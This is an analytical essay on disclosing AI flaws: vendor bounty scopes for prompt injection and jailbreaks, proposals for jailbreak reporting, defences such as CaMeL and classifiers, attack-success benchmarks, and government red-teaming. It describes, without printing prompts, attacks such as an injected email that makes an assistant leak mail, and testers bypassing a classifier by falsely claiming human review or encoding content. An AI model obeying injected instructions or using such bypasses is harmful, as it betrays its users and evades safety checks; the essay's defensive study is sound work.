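If OpenAI ran the email assistant, the injected email would breach confidentiality and fall within the policy. OpenAI might well fix the application and credit the researcher, but the flaw would probably not get a CVE number. The bug in the loading code probably wouldn't get one either if that code ran only on OpenAI's servers.

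OpenAI's rule is sensible in that customers can't install a fix on a vendor's server, but they may still want to know about the flaw. A law firm whose staff used an affected assistant, for example, would want to check whether any messages had gone to a stranger. Microsoft published a CVE record for EchoLeak and Amazon published one for the Kiro Web flaw, even though both companies fixed the flaws on their own servers. A vendor that follows OpenAI's rule will therefore have fewer CVE records than one that follows Microsoft's practice, even if their products are equally secure.

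Under the rule, the result also depends on how a developer delivers a model. If OpenAI published a model's weights for others to run, it would be distributing the model, and a flaw that had been server-side might qualify for a number. OpenAI would still have to accept that weights are software and that the flaw concerned security, not safety.

### Where four other developers draw the line

Under the bug bounty policy it published in May 2026, Anthropic pays for reports of flaws in its "infrastructure and code". Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, but people can report them by email. Anthropic also excludes denial-of-service attacks, which damage availability by knocking a system offline. A flaw can therefore be outside a bounty's scope and still be a vulnerability.

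Anthropic doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but it welcomes reports of ways around the permission box in Claude Code, which asks users for approval before the tool runs a command. It is working on a broader fix and warns that it may close many of these reports as duplicates. An injected email that got past a similar approval step would probably count as a flaw in the code, but if the email only distorted the day's summary, Anthropic might see that as a problem with the model's responses, which it excludes.

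Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is separate and requires an application. It pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests. The jailbreak must get past Anthropic's classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, and extract detailed information about biological threats. Neither programme pays for getting Claude to write one fraudulent letter.

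Google decides which AI flaws to accept largely by who is harmed. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI until October 2025, included prompt injections that affected a victim but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session. Google then moved AI flaws into a new programme, with rewards of up to $30,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

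SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks but will pay for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information without the user's approval. The injected email leaks such information, so it should qualify because of its effect, whatever Google calls the technique.

Microsoft similarly classifies the severity of security vulnerabilities in AI systems separately from harmful content. It applies these severity ratings to reports about its consumer Copilot products, according to *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025). Under its bounty terms from late 2024, prompt injections that affected only the attacker typically earned nothing. But Microsoft also recognises some flaws in models themselves. Piao and colleagues quote its description of inputs that reliably produce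 a highly unexpected output, which is close to the definition of an adversarial example.

Meta excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Piao and colleagues nevertheless count Meta among the nine vendors that most actively support AI reports. Both claims can be true, since Google and Anthropic are on the same list and also keep jailbreaks out of their main security programmes.

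These companies would also disagree with VulnCheck about the REMS flaw, in which a user got a chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. Under its earlier rules, Google accepted such reports only if the instructions contained sensitive information. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent users from extracting Claude's instructions, and publishes them itself.

The leaked training text is harder to classify. Google describes extracting training data as one of the new classes of bug that generative AI has brought, but under Anthropic's policy, a letter reproduced by the model could count as either an exposure of private data or a problem with the model's output. A researcher would probably have to submit the report to find out how Anthropic would classify it.

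### The complaint about jailbreak reports

In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave complained that researchers often have nowhere to report a jailbreak, that existing programmes silence participants, and that companies grade reports by standards nobody else can see. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research organisation, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

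In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, whose bounty terms direct problems with models to a safety address. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Piao and colleagues would count xAI's address as a reporting channel, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers outside the bounty programmes have no safe way to tell developers about jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That seems too strong in Anthropic's case. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a public form for universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats, and the May bounty policy listed an email address for jailbreaks generally. But as xAI's automated reply showed, a researcher can't assume that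 anyone will act on an email.

The confidentiality terms are a more serious problem for norm 13(j). Participants in Anthropic's model safety programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI that cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". They argue that such agreements can stop a researcher from ever telling a government or another developer about a jailbreak.

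This matters most when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately, and promises never to restrict such reports. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. A researcher is therefore free to warn other companies about an ordinary software bug, but it is unclear whether she may warn them about a jailbreak that she submits under a non-disclosure agreement.

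Some secrecy is reasonable, since anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They object to confidentiality agreements that never expire and make no exception for governments. Anthropic already offers looser terms in the programme for cyber jailbreaks that it launched alongside a proposed severity scale. Researchers in that programme sign no such agreement and may tell other vendors what they find.

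The complaint about grading follows from the same arrangement. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric and has sole discretion over what counts as substantial harmful information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company advertising its model's resistance to attack has a reason to give a successful jailbreak a low grade. They write that even the large developers, where Gleave's organisation has good contacts, dispute severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how often companies have graded reports unfairly, which would be hard to measure because the rubrics are secret.

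### Google's reason and the reply

Google wants to hear about jailbreaks but doesn't think a reward programme is the right place for them, so it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. SecurityWeek quotes Google's explanation that the programme exists to bring in reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a further reason from Google, that fixing content problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

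Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. This is a good reason to collect examples, but it doesn't fully answer Google's objection, because blocking one technique is easier than making a model refuse reliably. Even if Google is right that the underlying weakness will take years of work, a report of a current jailbreak is still useful. Google's reason better explains why it won't pay for every jailbreak than why it has no proper channel for the worst ones.

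The two authors also tried the feedback buttons. A user can mark an answer as offensive or unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't describe the method that produced the answer. Google warns on its form for reporting unlawful content that it may take no action. These tools suit a user reporting a single objectionable answer, but they are a poor way to report a technique that makes the model answer almost anything.

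Developers may also leave reports unanswered to limit their legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that any developer has done so for this reason, but they cite legal scholars' warning that a company's record of known risks could help people sue it for negligence.

### One report for every company affected

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rubrics, accept reports all year, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also allow researchers to tell governments and other affected developers sooner. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected company at once, and publish statistics on how long fixes take.

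Shayne Longpre of MIT and others made parts of this proposal earlier, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They argued for standard reports on AI flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. The legal protection matters because a company's promise not to sue usually covers only research that follows its disclosure policy. If the policy excludes jailbreaks, a researcher who tests for them can't be sure the promise applies to her.

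*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned some of these ideas into a tool. It first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. MITRE's form for ATLAS had 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form had seven. Most systems collected a model's name but not the details an engineer needs, such as its version and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product.

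Between June and August 2025, the developers of the FLARE-AI reporting form consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and CISA. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. People who file reports wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI therefore has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows further questions only where they are relevant.

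The FLARE-AI form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable report, which it doesn't store. The researcher can download the report and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and databases.

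CERT/CC is among the recipients, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say reports go directly into its coordination process. This is useful when a jailbreak works on several models, because the researcher wouldn't have to find the right person at each company.

Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw covers violations of policies on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so they avoid the argument over whether a developer's list of forbidden outputs is a security policy. They define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in identical words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that safety engineers commonly use the first term and security professionals the second.

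FLARE-AI is still at the demonstration stage. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and most of the people they consulted were from North America and Europe. It also relies on recipients choosing to act. The tool doesn't format reports for regulators, although some recipients can forward them to the authorities.

### What a government can encourage

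Many researchers already want to report jailbreaks but can't find a suitable recipient. Norm 13(j) is often understood as encouraging researchers, but a government that wanted it to work for AI would have to encourage vendors too. It could start by asking vendors that have no reporting channel to publish a security contact. This would also help with ordinary bugs, and it wouldn't require anyone to settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

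An exception for governments in non-disclosure agreements would probably do more for the second half of the norm, under which states should share information about available remedies. States can't share a mitigation for a jailbreak they don't know about, and without an exception the person who found it isn't allowed to tell them. The vendor could tell them, but then governments would learn only what the vendor chose to reveal. Developers would lose little secrecy if the government kept the prompts confidential.

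National coordinators could also take reports that vendors exclude. CERT/CC and CISA both accept reports about any company's systems, but Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know about such coordinators. Publicising them would be an easy way to encourage reporting. It would be harder to make a reluctant vendor respond. A coordinator can threaten to publish an ordinary bug after 45 days, and publication at least lets customers protect themselves. Publishing a working jailbreak would mostly help people who wanted to use it, so the coordinator might have to publish only a general description.

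Anthropic won't presume good faith for people who live in countries under US sanctions. If Iran or Cuba encouraged its researchers to report flaws in Claude, as the norm recommends, Anthropic's promise not to take legal action might not protect them. If sanctions law allowed it, they might instead report through national response teams, which the 2021 guidance suggests as a regular channel between countries.

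## Tests of whether model flaws can be fixed

On 3 May 2022, an AI security company called Preamble emailed OpenAI about a flaw in GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 would follow instructions that someone had slipped into text it was supposed to classify. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble recalls in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* that there was no quick fix, and that the flaw still existed months later, when other researchers found it and it went viral on Twitter.

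Preamble has an interest in this account because it sells protection for AI systems and wants credit for an early discovery. But the basic point is easy to confirm, since attackers can still sometimes get the best models of 2026 to follow injected instructions.

Norm 13(j) asks states to share information on "available remedies", so it matters whether model flaws have any. The injected email has a remedy that covers much of what the assistant does, though it can make the assistant less useful. Jailbreaks and the model's tendency to follow instructions wherever it finds them have only mitigations so far.

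### Why SQL injection has a remedy

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, the database attack in NVIDIA's argument against CVE numbers for models. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up orders by surname. A careless programmer joins whatever the customer types onto a database command and sends the result as one string. The database then works out which parts of the string are commands and which are values. If an attacker types a quotation mark, the surname ends early and the database reads the rest of his text as part of the command. He can then see everyone's orders.

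A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database parses it before receiving any customer's text. The program then sends the surname separately. The database compares it with the surnames on file but never parses it, so a quotation mark is treated as part of the name. This defence doesn't have to recognise attacks, so it also works against new ones. A reviewer can check that it is in place by reading the code.

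A language model has no equivalent step. The email application joins its standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email into one text, and splits that text into short pieces called tokens. The model uses all the tokens to predict the next one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned to give them some weight. The email's words have to influence the output for the model to summarise them, and nothing in the calculation prevents them from also acting as instructions.

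David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He warns that security professionals who treat the two attacks as alike will choose the wrong defences. He compares prompt injection instead to the "confused deputy", an older problem in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. The email assistant is such a deputy, because it can read the user's mailbox and the stranger can't. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises companies to reduce the risk and the impact, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

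This argument is based on how current models work, and it doesn't rule out a different kind of model that keeps instructions and data apart. David C writes only that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025. Neither statement means that every application built on a language model is insecure. A stranger who confuses the model may still achieve nothing if the application doesn't let the model do anything dangerous.

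David C calls prompt injection a "class of vulnerability" while arguing that it may have no complete fix. He evidently thinks a flaw can be a vulnerability even if it can't be completely fixed.

### What can change besides the code

A company that can't patch a model the way it patches software can still change the model or the software around it. The table compares the main options with an ordinary software patch. Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything it reads in a document.

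| Change | Complete? | How to test it | What it may break | Effect on weights people have already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Usually, for one bug | Repeat the attack and read the code | Other features, though ordinary tests often catch this | Fixes the software that runs them, once installed |
| Retraining | No | Try many attacks and count successes | Skills unrelated to the flaw | None, unless users switch to new weights |
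| Instruction hierarchy | No | Try many attacks and count successes | Tasks where a document's instructions are legitimate | None, unless users switch to new weights |
| Added classifier | No | Count missed attacks and blocked harmless requests | Harmless requests | None, unless whoever runs the model adds it |
| Limits on tools and privileges | Yes, for the actions they rule out | Ordinary software tests | Convenience and some features | Protects any copy used inside that application |

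Software patches and model retraining also differ in how well they can be tested, which matters as much as the difference in how complete the fixes are. An engineer can explain why a patched photo viewer no longer has its bug, but after retraining a model, she can report only how many times a particular set of attacks failed. An attacker can still try attacks outside that set.

Limits on a model's tools do little about jailbreaks, because the harm comes from the text the model writes. Developers have to rely on retraining and classifiers, but neither helps much once they have published the weights. A user who wants a fraudulent letter can run the old weights without the classifier.

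Leaked training text is a partial exception. If a model leaks a letter from its training data, retraining the model without that letter fully fixes that one leak, as long as no other copy remains in the data.

### What retraining and classifiers achieve

Retraining a model can make prompt injection succeed much less often. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested two retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that gives an AI agent simulated office tasks and plants hostile instructions in some of the material it reads. On tasks in the messaging service Slack, 24% of attacks on the original model succeeded. None succeeded against the version trained with the paper's own method, and 3% succeeded against an existing alternative called Meta-SecAlign.

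Retraining made the model considerably worse at the Slack tasks. With no attacker present, the original model completed 52% of them, the paper's version 33%, and Meta-SecAlign 29%. On the banking tasks, the paper's version improved on the original, from 25% to 44%, and Meta-SecAlign stayed at 25%. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 20 tasks of each kind, so each of these changes amounts to a handful of tasks. The results show that retraining can cause regressions, but they are a poor guide to how large the regressions usually are.

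Success against a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed tests often greatly overstated protection, although some defences that limit what an agent can do remained effective.

In the most encouraging experiment on jailbreaks, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024, *Rapid Response*) tested how well a company could defend itself after seeing just one example of each of six types. They had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each type, and used these to train a classifier that screens users' requests. Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of those types by 99.6%, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen by 93.6%. The system refused harmless requests only slightly more often.

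This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. It is a good argument for reporting, since the classifier would not have existed without the examples, but it is weaker evidence that the flaw can be fixed. The altered versions still worked about one-fifteenth as often as before, and a patient attacker can try more than 15 times. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is harder when the attacker doesn't report it. The altered jailbreaks were all variants of ones the company had seen, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would handle an entirely new one.

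### Results on current models

The models in those experiments are now old or small. Anthropic publishes the most detailed recent figures on prompt injection, though they mostly concern its own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, gives results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that the security company Gray Swan collected from public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

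By the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 later in the year, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rate for Opus 5 was now 4.8%, more than double the July figure. The newer tests also allowed for a change in how the product worked, described below, but a model's score can get worse just because people have found new attacks, whereas a patched photo viewer doesn't get its old bug back this way.

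Results depend even more on the attacker's skill. Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Shade succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, and it succeeded in 91%. Extra classifiers that check incoming material for injected instructions reduced this to 18%, but at least one attack still worked in every scenario. Anthropic regards the test as much harsher than real conditions, because Shade had practised on the same scenarios and real attackers rarely get 200 attempts unnoticed.

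The Decoder reported that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection for AI agents that browse the web, since no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. All of Anthropic's safeguards were switched on in those tests, so the result is good evidence that layers of protection work, but it doesn't show that the model itself has lost the weakness. In later browser tests on Fable 5.1, no attack got past the full safeguards either, but the attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

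The change in how the product worked apparently left users more exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for requests about hacking or biology, and when one of them blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the classifiers may have diverted the most dangerous requests to the older model. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the switch made no difference. Still, a company that adds a classifier for jailbreaks needs to test for prompt injection again.

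Even a very low attack success rate can matter. When Anthropic launched a browser extension with an earlier model, it wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker who sent the same email to a thousand inboxes could expect to hijack about one assistant.

### Separating control from data

Limits on an agent's tools, by contrast, don't require the model to resist prompt injections. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and suggest building agents that can do less.

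One example is an email and calendar assistant. The simplest protection is to ask the user before the assistant sends, moves or deletes anything. This is easy on a desktop computer but tiresome on a smartwatch. It also depends on the user's vigilance, and tired people approve things they shouldn't. Even a careful user might miss private information hidden in an ordinary-looking reply.

In a stricter design, the assistant commits to a plan before it reads any mail. If the user asks for a summary, the plan is to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the result. It contains no step for sending mail, so a stranger's email can't cause the assistant to send any. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to make the assistant only slightly less useful for most requests, since its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. But if the user asks for a reply to the attacker's email,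 sending is part of the plan, and the attacker may still influence the reply's contents.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, takes this idea further. It uses two models and some ordinary software:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program to carry out the request.
2. A quarantined model reads the emails when the program needs something from them. It can't use any tools, and the privileged model never sees its answers.
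3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action it can check a set of rules, such as one against sending private data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

CaMeL's design resembles a parameterised query, because the software fixes the commands before any untrusted text arrives. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), only two injections were counted as successful in the CaMeL team's own AgentDojo evaluation, and neither was a clear failure of the design. In one, the user had asked the agent to act on a document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly scored the quotation as a successful attack.

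Later tests found greater drawbacks to CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its rules on, but its usefulness fell sharply. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on a model called MiMo-v2.5. The paper also found that another design, Randori, was almost as secure without losing usefulness, so the loss may be avoidable. CaMeL also takes more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed about 2.8 times as much input text with CaMeL as with no defence.

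*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents that give one another work, using five models and an extended version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran it separately. Some attacks still succeeded because one agent could pass a stranger's text to another, which then treated it as an instruction from its user. In a demonstration, this led a team to send job applicants' details to an outsider even though every agent was running CaMeL. When the researchers also kept instructions and data separate between agents, no attacks succeeded. This made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the most capable models.

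The 0.2% figure comes from a test of CaMeL without its rules, so it seems to conflict with the 138 successes out of 141. The results probably differ because the attacks had different aims. Without rules, CaMeL stops a stranger from adding an action to the plan, but not from changing the details of an action that the user requested.

No design of this kind can make certain requests both safe and automatic. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The user has left the decision to the sender, and no software can separate the sender's instructions from the user's when the user has asked the assistant to follow them. Ma and colleagues likewise found that attacks succeeded much more often when users let the material the agent was reading determine what it did. The company can refuse such requests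 or require approval.

So companies have a remedy for the injected email in the cases that matter most. If the user wants a summary, the company can build an assistant that can't forward private messages, whatever a stranger writes. The company can verify this with ordinary tests, and the protection works with any model. The model is still as easy to confuse as before, and the stranger can still distort the summary.

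### What a state could tell another state

Suppose the email assistant's maker is in one country and many of its customers are in another. The first country's response team learns about the bug in the loading code and the injected email, and wants to act on norm 13(j). The table shows what the team's two notices might contain.

| Part of the notice | Loading bug | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
| Products affected | Named versions of the loading code | The assistant, and other applications that let the same model read strangers' mail and send messages |
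| What to do | Install the new version | Block sending while the assistant reads strangers' mail, or require approval |
| How to check | Look up the version number | Confirm that the application stops unapproved messages, even if the model tries to send them |
| Signs of an attack | Unexpected commands on the server | Unexpected outgoing mail and repeated failed actions |
| Risk that remains | None known from this bug | Distorted summaries, and messages that users approve by mistake |
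| When to update it | If someone finds the patch incomplete | When the model, the application or the known attacks change |

The notice about the injected email is longer and less certain, but a hospital's IT department could act on it the same day. Its advice about sending mail also applies to products whose makers have never heard of this assistant, while the loading bug matters only to people who run that code. The signs of an attack are useful too. David C recommends logging what a model reads and does, because attackers usually have to refine an injection and their failed attempts may reveal them.

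If the developer has also retrained the model, the notice could include test results, but a percentage alone would mislead. Opus 5's figures ranged from 2.7% to 91% depending on which version of Shade attacked it. The response team would need to give the model's version, the date, the number of attempts, the safeguards in use and whether the attacker could adapt. It should avoid the word "fixed", since a government reading it might let its ministries connect the assistant to sensitive mailboxes.

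The notice doesn't need to include the attacker's email. A hospital can turn on an approval step without knowing how the attacker worded the instructions, and leaving the wording out makes the notice safer to send to 50 governments.

A notice about the jailbreak would be much less useful, because the customers have nothing to install and are mostly not at risk. The response team could describe the technique in general terms and report that the developer had added a classifier. Other developers could use that information, so the receiving government's main job would be to pass it on to them.

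### Disclosing a flaw that has no remedy

If nobody can patch a flaw, there is no obvious point at which to end an embargo on it, and the flaw may become known anyway. Preamble published its report on 22 September 2022, 142 days after emailing OpenAI. That was more than three times CERT/CC's usual deadline, and other people had already found the flaw independently.

Preamble argues that when a flaw has no permanent solution, applying mitigations and notifying the public may be all that anyone can do. According to its *5 Years of Defending AI*, the company had also designed a defense at the time, which marked tokens as trusted or untrusted so that a model could tell commands from data. Secrecy kept that idea from other developers as well as from attackers. The secrecy probably did little harm in 2022, when models had few connections to other systems, but it would be much riskier now that assistants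 can read and send email.

A reasonable argument against publicizing flaws is that public knowledge helps only if defenders act on it, and they were slow to act on SQL injection. David C recounts that people first described it in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Companies could be even slower to address prompt injection, because SQL injection has a complete fix while the measures against prompt injection are awkward and partial. Attackers would have the information throughout.

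Much of the disagreement goes away if "disclosing the flaw" means describing the weakness without publishing a working attack. Attackers already know that assistants may obey instructions in the emails they read. Many of the companies that build assistants don't fully appreciate this risk, and they can protect their users once they do. The exact wording of a successful injection is more useful to attackers than to an application's designer, who should assume that some wording will work.

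The case for private reporting is even stronger for jailbreaks. The developer is almost the only defender, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a single example can be very useful to it, whereas a published one mostly helps people who want to use the jailbreak. Customers and governments can use test results to learn that a model is easy to jailbreak.

Flaws that affect several vendors complicate private reporting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so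 the results may exaggerate how easily attacks transfer. Even so, if a researcher reports such an attack to only one vendor, the other vendors' customers remain exposed, while publishing it exposes everyone.

The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. They gave the full set to the British and American government institutes that test AI. They released to the public the testing software, an analysis of the attack strategies and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. None of those 95 attacks had worked on any closed model. This is probably the best example of how to disclose flaws that nobody can fully fix, because the people who could use the details received them without waiting for a patch.

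Choosing attacks that worked only on open-weight models protected the closed models' customers, but people who run Qwen on their own computers can't count on anyone else to update it. Dziemian and colleagues don't name Alibaba, which develops Qwen, among the developers that helped design the competition. Two governments also now hold a large collection of working attacks on products used worldwide. They received it for research on defences, but other states must rely on the two governments' own account of how they use it, and some of those states have already complained about the stockpiling of ordinary vulnerabilities. Sharing the resulting mitigations more widely would be one way to answer that complaint, and is close to what the second half of norm 13(j) recommends.

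## National laws and government guidance on AI flaws

Governments put norm 13(j) into effect mainly through domestic laws and guidance on who should report what to whom. Some of these rules cover AI flaws more clearly than the UN texts do. Since September 2026, EU law has required the makers of many products to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker has exploited a vulnerability. This duty would probably apply to the injected email if the victim had installed the assistant, but probably not to the jailbreak. British officials have published advice on reporting jailbreaks, though under a different name. A guide to disclosure programmes that agencies from four countries published in July 2026 doesn't mention AI.

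### What government testers reported in 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received the attacks from the prompt injection competition. They also look for flaws themselves by testing products from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies cooperate voluntarily.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate users on websites where they had logged in. At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections in the product. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time.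 OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

CAISI's attack combined ordinary software flaws with a prompt injection, and a company can stop such an attack by fixing just one of the flaws. OpenAI doesn't specify which one it fixed, but a software flaw is much more likely, so the speed of the fix isn't evidence that OpenAI can cure prompt injection in a day. The case is a better argument for letting one report cover both kinds of flaw, because if CAISI had looked only at the software, it would have found two bugs with no apparent use to an attacker.

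From May 2025, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers further. Several of the flaws were configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Even a definition of vulnerability that covers only software, hardware and configuration would include these mistakes, although they resulted in jailbreaks.

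Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers. The testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Anthropic calls this prompt injection, but it was closer to a jailbreak, since the aim was to get forbidden output past a safeguard. Another jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one encoding.

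Both companies call all these flaws vulnerabilities. So does the AI Security Institute (AISI), which writes in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its experts help developers "identify vulnerabilities". Computer Weekly quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, using the word in the same way. This is some evidence of how British officials use the word, but they may be using it as loosely as the UN experts sometimes did.

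The arrangement goes beyond the first half of norm 13(j) because the governments found and reported the flaws themselves. They also had help that ordinary researchers lack. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the private reasoning of its monitoring models, and it switched off the system that would have banned AISI's accounts.

The arrangement does less to meet the second half of the norm, on sharing remedies. Another developer could use Anthropic's account, for example, to check whether a false claim of human review bypasses its own classifiers. But neither company mentions passing the details to any government besides the two that took part.

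### Britain's advice on safeguard bypasses

In early September 2025, Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI published advice for developers who want outsiders to report jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the advice as a way to explore how far cyber security approaches can help with generative AI. Kate S and Kirk use the term "safeguard bypasses". According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes.

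Kate S and Kirk drew much of their advice from ordinary software disclosure, starting with the NCSC's existing toolkit. They want developers to have mature security and disclosure processes before inviting reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also recommend a clear scope and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs.

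A programme's scope needs more detail for jailbreaks than for bugs. A researcher who has run commands on someone else's server knows she has succeeded, but with a jailbreak the developer has to decide how harmful an answer must be to count. Kate S and Kirk want the scope to define success for participants. They also want developers to review their own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find before opening a programme. That seems wise, because jailbreaks are easy to find and early participants would otherwise send many reports of the same ones.

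They leave open how to mitigate the weaknesses that people report, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how public a programme should be. These questions all have familiar answers for an ordinary bug like the photo viewer's. Britain has therefore borrowed the procedure for receiving reports, but the later steps remain unsettled.

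The term "safeguard bypass" lets British officials encourage reports about jailbreaks without deciding whether jailbreaks are vulnerabilities. Another government therefore could not cite the advice as proof that Britain thinks norm 13(j) covers jailbreaks. The NCSC is less cautious about prompt injection, which David C calls a class of vulnerability.

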